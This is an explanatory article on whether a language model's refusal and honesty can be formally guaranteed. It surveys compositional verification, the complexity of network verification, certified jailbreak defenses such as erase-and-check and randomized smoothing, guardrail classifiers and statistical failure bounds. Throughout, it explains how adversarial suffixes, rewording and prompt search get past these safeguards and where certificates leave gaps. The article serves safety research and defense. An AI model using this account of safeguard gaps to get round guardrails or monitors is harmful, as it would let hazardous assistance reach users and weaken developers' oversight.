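# Can the safety of a frontier language model be guaranteed part by part?

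## What would it mean to guarantee safety part by part?

Compositional verification is a way of proving that a large system behaves as intended. Engineers divide the system into parts, prove a statement about each part, and then prove that these statements together imply the desired statement about the whole system. The method has a long record in hardware and control software, but it is much less clear whether it can work for a frontier language model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The two properties people most want from such a model are that it refuses to give hazardous assistance and that it does not deceive.

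Both are safety properties, which state what a model must never do, or must always do, over a given set of inputs. A safety property written precisely enough to check is a specification. A guarantee is a proved statement that holds for every case it covers, or with a proved probability. Testing is weaker than a guarantee. If a model refuses a million hazardous prompts in testing, the developer has learned a good deal about similar prompts but has not proved that the model will refuse the next one.

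### What a transformer computes

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Large models have dozens of layers, and each layer makes two additions.

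Attention makes the first addition, and it is the only step that moves information between tokens. For the token at position n, an attention head scores every position m up to n by taking the dot product of a vector computed from token n (the query) and one computed from token m (the key). It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to average another set of vectors computed from the same tokens, and adds the result to the stream at position n. A layer runs many heads in parallel.

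The MLP (multilayer perceptron) makes the second addition, working on one token's vector at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The classic choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds a multiple of its own fixed output vector to the stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a whole layer comes to two lines:

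x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

Apart from picking each next token, a transformer does only fixed arithmetic, so a safety property of a transformer is a statement about a mathematical function and could in principle be proved. However, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain random sampling every harmful text has some tiny chance of appearing. A guarantee must therefore either bound that chance or assume a stricter rule, such as always taking the most probable token.

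The harder difficulty is that nobody designed the parts. Programmers write ordinary software modules for a stated purpose, but a transformer's weights come out of training, with no record of what each layer does. To study what happens inside, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. They often look for a direction, a fixed vector d in activation space, and treat its strength in an activation x, the dot product d·x, as a measure of a concept's presence. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to detect a concept from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use through ablation, which means switching off or removing a component, for instance by replacing x with x − (d·x)d for a d of length one, and checking how the output changes.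 A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. These objects need not have clear boundaries, partly because of superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions.

### Contracts and the composition rule

The standard tool for joining proofs is the contract, which states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. In the simplest composition rule, if part 1 guarantees A, and part 2 guarantees P whenever A holds, then the whole guarantees P. Nobody has to examine the two parts running together to establish this.

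Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, applied the rule to a car with an automatic braking system. A neural network classifies camera images of traffic lights, and conventional software brakes according to the class it receives. The property P is that whenever the image shows a red light, the car's velocity reaches zero within three seconds. Checking P on the whole system is infeasible because there are 256^(1,800,000) possible color images of 1000 by 600 pixels. So they split the system at the network's output. The braking software and the vehicle get the contract "if the class is red, the velocity reaches zero within three seconds", which doesn't involve images and can be checked with standard tools. The network has to guarantee that an image of a red light always gets the class "red".

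That last statement is the problem, because there is no formal definition of "an image of a red light" to prove it against. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead group training images with the same known label into clusters, draw a region around each cluster's center, and ask a solver to prove that every image in the region gets the center's label. The network's contract is the set of region statements that the solver proved. This approach is sensible, but it changes the conclusion. The composed proof yields P only for images inside proved regions, so it does not cover a red light that falls outside all of them. For those cases, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that detects such images while the car is running and triggers a fail-safe action. Their braking system example illustrates the method and is not a finished proof about a real car.

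By 2026 the method had machine-checked examples. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write a system as W(S(N)): a neural network N inside conventional software S inside a physical world W. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, they look for a condition ψ on the network alone and prove two things:

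ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

A specialized network solver handles the left half. The right half doesn't involve the actual network, so a mathematician can prove it in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

Daggitt and colleagues use a running example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 per time step, the position sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the car must never leave the road, however long it drives. The neural network controlling the car must keep its output within 1.25 of b − 2a whenever the current sensor reading a and the previous reading b both lie between −3.25 and 3.25. A network of any size and internal structure is acceptable if it stays that close to this simple linear rule. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car stays on the road using four different theorem provers. In one of them,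 they also proved the safety of a medical device with a neural controller, whose physics is modeled in continuous time. In earlier work of this type, researchers joined the two halves of the proof with pen and paper.

In both cases, the network is treated as a single part and only the system around it is divided. Daggitt and colleagues explain that a network stores what it has learned as bare numbers, and so it "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". A language model is nearly all network. Some ordinary software surrounds it, and separate classifiers may screen its inputs and outputs, but the knowledge and the refusals are inside the network. Guaranteeing the model's safety part by part would therefore mostly mean dividing the network itself, which the successful examples avoid.

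However a system is divided, the contracts between its parts must be compatible. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for this in networks of interacting control systems. First, what each part guarantees must satisfy what its neighbors assume about it. Second, the assumptions must not be circular. If two parts each rely on the other, both can fail without violating their contracts, because each contract applies only when the other part behaves as assumed. A single pass through a transformer avoids this circularity because its layers run in a fixed order. Generation feeds the output back in as input, so a proof about a whole reply needs induction over tokens.

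Kanno and colleagues also note a drawback of dividing a system into smaller parts. The analysis of each part has to treat everything outside it as uncertain, within the limits of the part's assumptions. Smaller parts are easier to analyze, but more of the system then counts as outside disturbance, so the guarantees that can still be proved are more conservative.

### A model that refuses in two steps

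Suppose a language model refuses in two steps. Part 1, in the earlier layers, recognizes every hazardous request, and part 2, in the later layers, refuses every request that part 1 recognized. A request counts as recognized if the strength of a certain direction r in the residual stream is above a threshold t at the request's last token. Since every hazardous request pushes r above t, and r above t produces a refusal, the composition rule implies that the model refuses every hazardous request.

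A real model may contain nothing this tidy, but the example shows what someone would have to supply for that one line to count as a proof.

- A specification of "hazardous". It has to settle, for every possible prompt, whether the prompt belongs to the set, and it has to do so without consulting the model. If "hazardous" just means "whatever part 1 flags", the theorem is true and worthless.
- A proof for each part. For part 1 it must cover every hazardous prompt in every language, disguise and length allowed. For part 2 it must cover every activation vector with r above t that part 1 could hand over, including vectors that no test prompt ever produced.
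- A statement of what passes between them. If the proof about part 1 delivers a strength above 4, and the proof about part 2 needs a strength above 5, both proofs can be flawless and the model can still answer a hazardous request.
- A proof that no other route leads to the harmful answer.

The last item is easy to overlook because the braking example meets it almost automatically. The designers connected the components so that the traffic light can influence the brakes only through the label the network sends. A transformer has no such restriction. Every layer reads the same residual stream, and attention heads in late layers can fetch information directly from the tokens of the request. Suppose researchers have found a group of late components that respond to r by raising the probability of a refusal, and have proved that they always do so. Other components may still read the request directly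 and raise the probability of a helpful answer by more. The guarantee about the refusing components would then be true but would not ensure a refusal. For part 2, the rule requires a guarantee about the reply, which depends on everything that adds to the stream.

The specification poses a different problem, because whether a question about a pathogen is hazardous may depend on who is asking and what they asked earlier. A series of harmless questions can also add up to a harmful answer. The specification must define refusal too, since a reply can open with an apology and then supply the instructions. A model that refuses everything satisfies the property, so a usable model needs a second property covering the requests it should answer. Deception is even harder to specify, because the specification would have to relate what a model outputs to something like what it internally represents as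 true.

### Why not check the whole model at once?

Cutting a model up is demanding, so one might instead leave it whole, state the property, and have a solver check it. People do this for small networks, but the obstacle for larger ones is how quickly the work grows with size.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied the simplest version of the problem, which asks whether a network of ReLU neurons has any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. If the output constraints describe a violation, any such input is a counterexample, and proving that none exists guarantees safety for the inputs the constraints allow. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found (here, by running the network on the proposed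 input).

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses, each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Let each variable be a network input with the value 0 or 1, and compute a negation as 1 − x. For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3, build a node with the value

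1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

Each clause's node equals 1 if at least one of its three entries is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum of the nodes for all n clauses can reach n exactly when the formula has a solution. If inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a few more neurons force them to stay very close to 0 or 1. Suppose the network gives the forbidden output when the sum reaches n. Then a method that could quickly find the forbidden output or prove its absence in every network would also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

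The difficulty is that each ReLU neuron can be on or off. Once a solver has fixed all of them, only easy linear algebra remains, but n neurons have up to 2^n on-off patterns. Good solvers rule out most of these without checking them one by one, and Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Still, the worst case for 300 ReLUs is about 10^90 patterns, and a frontier model has millions of neurons. Decomposition is attractive because it can reduce this number. With ten separate parts of 30 neurons each, even exhaustive checking would cover only about 10^10 patterns in total. That total excludes the work of finding statements to connect the ten parts, which Păsăreanu and colleagues describe as the main challenge and typically a difficult manual process.

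Transformers are no easier in theory. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked whether a given transformer accepts any input. For an idealized class of transformers with unlimited input length, no algorithm can answer this in every case. Capping the length makes the problem solvable, but it is still NP-complete or harder, depending on how the cap is written. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied transformers with a simplified form of attention that copies from the single best-scoring position. For these transformers, the same problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory exponential in the size of their input.

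The theorem of Katz and colleagues still holds after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow set out the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, but still far faster than any polynomial. NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis, because it is a statement about which problems translate into which. Whether NP problems have polynomial-time algorithms (P versus NP) remains open.

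Some sharper results about verification did depend on the hypothesis. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed that if the hypothesis holds, the brute-force method, which enumerates all the regions of input space on which a ReLU network is linear, is essentially optimal. Because the hypothesis has been refuted, that conclusion is no longer supported, though it may still be true. The NP-hardness results in the same paper do not depend on the hypothesis.

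The refutation also doesn't give anyone a faster verifier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods in today's practical 3-SAT solvers.

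These theorems concern the worst case. They show that some networks are very hard to check, but a network produced by training might be easier. The difficulty does not always depend on precisely set weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, no exact method is fast on average for every starting network, even after small random noise is added to every weight. The paper does not show that typical trained networks are hard to check. The case for decomposition therefore rests on both worst-case theory and experience of scale, and the theory alone does not rule out that somebody will one day verify a particular large model whole.

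### Localized, identified, decomposed

Much of the evidence about the insides of language models comes from interpretability research, but a discovery there is not necessarily progress toward a proof of safety. Three different claims are easy to confuse here.

Localization is the finding that changing a small part of a model changes a particular behavior. In the two-step model, a researcher ablates the direction r, sends a few hundred hazardous prompts, and finds that the model no longer refuses them. This shows that refusals on those prompts depend on r, but not that r rises for every hazardous prompt.

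Reliably identifying a part requires more than localizing a behavior. Different methods and different sets of examples must lead to the same part, and that part must do the same job on inputs nobody used to find it. If refusal depends on a chain of steps, for example, disabling any one step stops it, so two teams may report different components as "the" location of refusal and both have sound ablation results.

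Decomposition, the claim that matters for a guarantee, is that the model can be divided into components whose separate guarantees, together with a composition rule, imply the safety property. Even a perfectly identified refusal direction does not establish this, because the proof about part 1 must still cover every hazardous prompt, and the proof about part 2 must still rule out the other routes to a harmful answer. Decomposition also does not strictly need the other two claims. In principle, one could prove numerical bounds on what each layer passes to the next and chain them into a bound on the output, without finding a component that recognizes hazards.

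## Can safety be guaranteed one region of inputs at a time?

The simplest division leaves the model whole and splits up its inputs. The composition rule is then proof by cases. If the regions together contain every hazardous prompt, and the model refuses every prompt in each region, then it refuses every hazardous prompt. Regions pass nothing to one another, so there are no contracts to match. But someone still has to prove that the model refuses throughout each region and that every hazardous prompt lies in at least one of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided traffic light images this way, and their regions left gaps.

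### Balls around pictures, and why text has none

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each color. Researchers take a labeled picture c and a small number ε, and consider every picture x whose numbers all differ from those of c by at most ε:

|x_i − c_i| ≤ ε for every i.

This set is usually called an ε-ball, although with distance measured this way it is a cube. If ε is small enough, every point in the ball is a picture of the same thing, so the right label for the center is right for the whole ball. For example, a red light is still a red light after each pixel gets one percent darker. If a solver proves that the network gives the right label throughout the ball, it has shown that the network correctly labels a vast number of pictures nobody tested. This requires one labeled example and a judgment about how large ε can be, but no formal definition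 of "an image of a red light".

For a prompt, the closest equivalent to darkening pixels is replacing tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million neighbors that differ from it in one place. A computer could test them all, but they don't all mean the same thing, since a single "not" can reverse a request. Sentences that mean the same thing can have very different wording. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must by law admit to being a machine. It has to recognize "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as the same question, although they have almost no words in common. Someone with a hazardous request can also change every token by switching to another language.

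There are too many prompts to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 10^5 tokens, there are (10^5)^20 = 10^100 prompts of exactly 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Frontier models accept prompts thousands of times longer. The regions therefore have to be large, and to be useful they have to be defined by meaning, such as "every request for help with making a nerve agent". There is no agreed specification of such a set.

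One way around this is to work with embeddings, vectors that a language model computes for whole sentences. Similar sentences tend to get nearby vectors, and it is easy to draw a ball around a vector. However, only a tiny fraction of the points in such a ball are embeddings of actual sentences, a problem Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. They found that smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences. In the extreme case, every ball passes verification but none contains an unseen sentence.

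They got better results by generating variants of a sentence, computing their embeddings and drawing a box around them. More of these boxes passed verification, and more new variants fell inside them. The verified networks had only about 10,000 parameters and took precomputed embeddings as input. A box can still contain sentences that don't share the original's meaning. When the researchers had a language model rephrase a user's question about whether the chatbot was human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence's embedding falls in a verified box, the network is certain to misclassify it.

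### A worst-case proof for a guardrail classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the box method to guardrail classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. A guardrail classifier is a separate model that scores how harmful a text is, so that software can block anything above a threshold. The researchers trained three classifiers to score text for toxicity, starting from BERT and GPT-2, two small, older language models, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

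For each text, the classifier computes a final activation x. A last step, the classification head, turns x into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Kezins and colleagues collected the activations of 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, so that each entry x_i lies between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. They then asked whether the head gives every point in the box a score above the threshold. Since σ always rises with z, it is enough to find the lowest z in the box:

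z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

The formula works because each entry can vary freely within its own limits. An entry's worst value is its lower limit if the weight w_i is positive and its upper limit if w_i is negative. Finding these values takes one pass through the weights. The NP-completeness of network verification does not apply here, because the head has no ReLU neurons.

Suppose a head has two inputs, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.1, and a box in which x_1 runs from 0.5 to 1.0 and x_2 from −0.2 to 0.8. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the score is lowest at the corner (0.5, 0.8). There, z_min = 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the score is σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57. The whole box therefore passes at the threshold of 0.48 that Kezins and colleagues used for BERT, but the corner is a counterexample at their Llama threshold of 0.80.

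Kezins and colleagues found a counterexample in every configuration of real boxes they tried. They tested a single box and several smaller boxes around clusters, for all three classifiers, with a stricter and a looser way of setting the threshold.

This result is less informative than it sounds. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold in the study. A single box around all the texts includes these, so it was bound to fail, and running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have shown the same problem. The formula would be more informative for a classifier that scored every known toxic text correctly, because it would then check the space between them. But a counterexample found there would be an activation that might not correspond to any text, and the researchers point out that nobody can turn such an activation back into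 a prompt.

If a box had passed, the guarantee would be that the classifier flags any text whose activation lies in the box. In the two-step model of refusal, this is a contract for part 2. Part 1 would need a proof that harmful texts produce activations in the box. No such proof exists, and it would require bounds on everything the layers below the head can output.

Kezins and colleagues measured how often harmful texts fall inside the box by drawing boxes from the activations of 9,900 toxic texts and testing them on 100 others. For Llama-3.1-8B, only 23% of the activations from those 100 texts fell inside the single box, and using several boxes raised this to 28% at best. The classifier flagged all 100 toxic texts in its test set. A certificate for the box would therefore have excluded most of the toxic texts that the classifier correctly flags.

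Kezins and colleagues attribute the 23% to how widely the larger model spreads its representations of toxicity. The number of dimensions probably matters too. An activation is outside the box if it sets a new high or low in even one entry, and activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. A new text drawn like the other 9,900 has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of setting a new high or low in any given entry, so it would set roughly 0.8 of them on average. A larger box would contain more texts, but z_min can only fall as a box grows, making the proof harder.

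The same study tried a probabilistic version. The researchers fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculated what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted distributions and can be far from the share of real toxic texts that a classifier catches, which was 86% for BERT and 100% for Llama on the test examples.

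A certificate about activations also no longer applies once the developer updates the model, because new weights produce new activations. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated updates by adding noise to the embeddings that a simple toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's ability to tell toxic from harmless comments fell from 85% to 50%, where 50% is guessing, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. The paper describes the noise as a rotation of about one degree, but by its own formula for random noise, independent noise of size 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions rotates a vector of length one by about 30 degrees. The experiment therefore shows that such a classifier can fail without warning, but not that an ordinary update would cause this.

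A further gap arises when the region lies inside the model that writes the reply. *BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a method for pushing a model's activations toward a safe region learned from examples. The paper claims no worst-case guarantee, because the examples are finite and later layers can still turn a safe-looking activation into unsafe text.

### Covering 10^100 prompts with 21 checks

An older method, erase-and-check, does not use activations. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed it in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), in response to attacks that researchers were finding that year. An attacker could make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse by appending a string of nonsense tokens, and a computer could search for such strings automatically.

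The procedure needs a filter that labels any text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d erased tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions as harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt.

To prove this, suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker appends a string of at most d tokens. One of the erased versions removes exactly that string and leaves P, which the filter flags. With d = 20 and 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover every one of them, however the attacker found it. So a huge number of inputs does not by itself prevent a proof. It helps that the region can be defined simply in terms of tokens, as a known request followed by any short string.

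The theorem applies to every request that the filter flags in its original form. Researchers have to test how many hazardous requests meet that condition. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection. A smaller classifier trained for the task flagged all 120 of its test requests. These "certified" rates are ordinary test results on unmodified requests, and the theorem extends them to all variants of those requests with short suffixes. The theorem gives no protection if the filter misses a hazardous request, and requests that an attacker rewrites instead of adding to are outside the region.

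The method needs more computation to cover more general attacks. The number of versions to check grows with the prompt's length times d if the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, and like the length to the power d if the extra tokens can be scattered. In the scattered case, the fast classifier's average time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds with no erasing to 28 seconds with up to six erased tokens. Erasing can also cause false alarms by cutting a safe prompt such as "How do I kill a process in Linux?" to "How do I kill a". Still, the version with Llama 2 labeled 97% of safe prompts correctly when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

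Erase-and-check is a wrapper, a procedure placed around a model to decide what gets through. Its theorem would hold even if the model had no safety training. This makes the guarantee easy to reuse with other models, but it provides no evidence about whether the model itself would refuse a harmful request.

Later wrappers use random changes instead of systematic erasing. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The paper assumes instead that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This assumption is more realistic, but ε comes from measurements on known attacks, so a new kind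 of attack could invalidate the guarantee.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a random selection of the user's tokens from the model, repeating this many times and taking a majority vote. If each run keeps 5 tokens out of 20, an attacker who replaces one token can change at most a quarter of the votes, because only a quarter of the runs include that token. A majority above 75% is therefore safe. However, the paper's condition for certifying safety is looser than this argument allows. In this example it would certify any majority, including one of 60%, which the attacker could reduce to 35%. The paper also reports that in tests the defense cut the success rate of one class of automated attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, a result that doesn't depend on the condition.

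### How often does the model fail?

If nobody can prove that a model never fails, it may still be possible to prove that it rarely does. The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, a statistical method from 1934. Someone draws n independent samples, counts the failures, and calculates the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count. With no failures the calculation is simple. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

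p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

If 10,000 samples produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 (3.7 in 10,000 with the two-sided interval). The method guarantees a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time, provided the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as later use. It requires no access to the model's weights.

But 3 in 10,000 is a weak bound for a widely used model. Over a billion queries, it allows 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion samples with no failures.

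The bound also doesn't hold when an adversary chooses the prompts, because it applies only to prompts drawn from the tested distribution. Suppose that one in a million prompts from that distribution gets a harmful answer every time. A test with 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of missing all such prompts, but an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly and succeed every time.

A bound of this type can also apply to a single prompt, in which case the samples are different replies to it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives lower bounds on the probability of harm for a single prompt. It treats the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token, so the probability of a partial reply is the product of its token probabilities. The algorithm explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of branches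 where the partial reply already counts as harmful. Since the branches it counts don't overlap, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm.

The algorithm uses directions in the residual stream that separate harmful from harmless replies to decide where to search. If a direction is misleading, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still correct. Interpretability therefore contributes to a proved bound without anyone having to prove anything about the directions.

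In one experiment, Microsoft's Phi-4 model received a request for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to about 0.26. With the same budget, the tree search proved that this probability was at least 3 × 10^−14. For a similar request to Llama 3.2 3B, the best lower bound was about 6 × 10^−7, or some 600 harmful replies per billion requests. In both cases, any reply containing at least one of three chemical names counted as harmful, regardless of its other content. Lower bounds like these can show that a model is not perfectly safe on a prompt, but they cannot certify that it is safe enough. Extending the method to many prompts is future work.

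*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for precisely describing distributions of prompts. For example, a program can store hazardous questions in a network that links related ones, pick a random path of three questions, ask a model all three in one conversation, and have a judge check every answer. Each conversation is one sample, and the Clopper-Pearson method turns the results into a bound. The samples are independent and identically distributed only if the judge starts afresh each time and does not change during the test.

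Using Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, gave wrong and unsafe answers with a probability of at least 90% in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. A lower bound on failure still applies to what an attacker can achieve, because the attacker can always draw prompts from the tested distribution, but an upper bound does not, because the attacker can also use prompts from outside it.

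Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest available for deployed language models, because existing verifiers don't scale to them and developers keep the weights of many models private. Their argument describes current tools fairly, but it doesn't prove that stronger certificates are impossible.

The same statistics can bound the risk of a model wrapped in safety software. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a guardrail model checks a reply while the main model is writing it. If a passage looks unsafe, the software deletes it and has the model try again. Kang and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the average risk of the finished replies from a set of calibration prompts, and select settings meant to keep that risk below a chosen level. When the level was 0.10, every setting they selected kept the risk below it on two public collections of harmful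 requests, including requests with automatically optimized attack strings.

However, the risk is defined as one minus the guardrail model's "safe" score. If the guardrail model scores a harmful passage as safe, the software lets it through and the risk calculation also counts it as safe. The bound is valid for the score, but how well it reflects real harm depends on the guardrail model's accuracy, which the theorem doesn't address. An average risk of 0.10 is also a far looser limit than 3 in 10,000.

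### Adding up the regions

Probabilistic bounds have their own composition rule. Suppose a developer divides all expected queries into ten topics and finds no failures in 10,000 independent samples from each. If each topic's bound holds with 99.5% confidence, all ten hold together with at least 95% confidence. At 99.5% confidence, the upper bound for each topic is about 5.3 failures per 10,000 queries. The overall failure rate is an average of the ten topic rates, weighted by how often each topic comes up, so if all ten bounds hold, it can't exceed about 5.3 in 10,000.

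If the developer instead drew all 100,000 samples from the overall mix of queries and again saw no failures, the bound would be 0.3 in 10,000, almost 18 times tighter. But that bound applies only to the mix that was sampled. If chemistry questions became ten times as common next month, it would no longer hold, while the bound built from topics still would.

A guarantee based on sampled chemistry prompts does not protect against an attacker who searches within chemistry for the one wording that works. Narrower topics leave the attacker fewer wordings to choose from, but each topic needs its own samples. The attacker has no choice left only when every region is a single prompt, which would take 10^100 regions for prompts of 20 tokens.

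## Can proofs about layers or circuits be assembled into a proof about the whole model?

We could divide up the model instead of the prompts. The layers are the natural place to start because they run in a fixed order, and everything that layer 41 receives comes from layer 40. Verifiers for small neural networks already work layer by layer.

### How a bound passes from layer to layer

The user picks a set of inputs, such as an ε-ball around a picture. The verifier computes a set that is certain to contain every activation the first layer can produce from those inputs. It then treats this set as the input to the second layer, computes another set, and continues to the output. If no output in the final set violates the property being checked, the property holds for every input in the original set. Each step is a contract guaranteeing that activations that enter layer k inside one known set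 leave it inside another.

The exact sets have complicated shapes, so the verifier replaces each with a simpler set that is somewhat too large. The simplest choice is again a box, with fixed limits for each number. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and a layer has two neurons:

h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x).

The next layer adds the two neurons' outputs. The sum equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. But each output separately ranges from 0 to 1, so the box gives an upper bound of 2. The box includes a corner where both outputs equal 1, which no input produces.

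Better verifiers bound each value with straight lines instead of single numbers. On this range, h1 never lies above the line (x + 1)/2, and h2 never lies above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1. The CROWN family of verifiers works this way. However, the lines are usually approximations too, and errors in earlier bounds carry over into every later one.

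These errors can multiply. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer stretches the difference between two inputs' activations by at most a factor of 1.1. A layer satisfies this if the update it adds to the residual stream changes by at most a tenth as much as the layer's input does. The whole model then stretches the difference by at most 1.1^80, or about 2,000. This bound allows a difference of 0.01 at the input to grow to about 20 at the output, which is rarely tight enough to prove anything.

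The true stretch may be far smaller. In a model whose layers act on just two numbers, odd layers might multiply the first number by 1.1 and the second by 0.9, while even layers do the reverse. Every layer has a maximum stretch of 1.1, but each consecutive pair multiplies both numbers by 0.99, so 80 layers shrink every difference to 67% of its original size. The layer-by-layer bound is too large by a factor of about 3,000. Getting the better figure requires analyzing neighboring layers together, which gives up some of the benefit of analyzing them separately.

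A developer could also train the model so that its layers stretch less. To keep the total stretch of 80 layers below 10, each layer could stretch by a factor of only about 1.03. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue against this approach in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. They write that such limits "compound pessimistically across layers" and prevent attention from concentrating sharply on a few tokens, which a capable model needs to do.

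### A contract between two middle layers

A contract for refusal at the boundary between layers 40 and 41 needs a set S of activations. Every hazardous prompt must produce activations in S, and the layers from 41 onward must turn everything in S into a refusal.

If a model refuses every hazardous prompt, such sets exist. The smallest contains exactly the activations that hazardous prompts produce, and the largest contains every activation that leads to a refusal. Neither is useful, because describing the smallest requires a list of all hazardous prompts, and checking whether an activation belongs to the largest requires running the rest of the model. A useful S lies between them and has a short description, such as "the strength of r is above t" in the two-step model of refusal.

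Nobody knows how to write such a description for "hazardous". In the braking example, the statement connecting the parts was about the label "red", which people had defined before anyone trained the network. Nobody defines in advance what the numbers in a middle layer mean, so researchers would have to discover which region of activation space corresponds to hazard, and they could check it only against examples. A box around known examples is precise but can miss most new ones, as Kezins and colleagues found with toxic texts.

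Attention makes the description of S longer because late layers can read the residual stream of every earlier token, so S has to constrain all those streams at once. For a 1,000-token prompt in a model with 8,000 numbers per token, S is a region in a space of eight million dimensions, and each prompt length needs its own version of S.

### Joining the blocks of GPT-2

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) avoid defining hazard by asking how much replacing words in a sentence with synonyms can change a language model's activations. For each token, they take the embeddings of its synonyms and form the smallest convex set that contains them. Together, these sets cover every combination of synonyms without listing each one.

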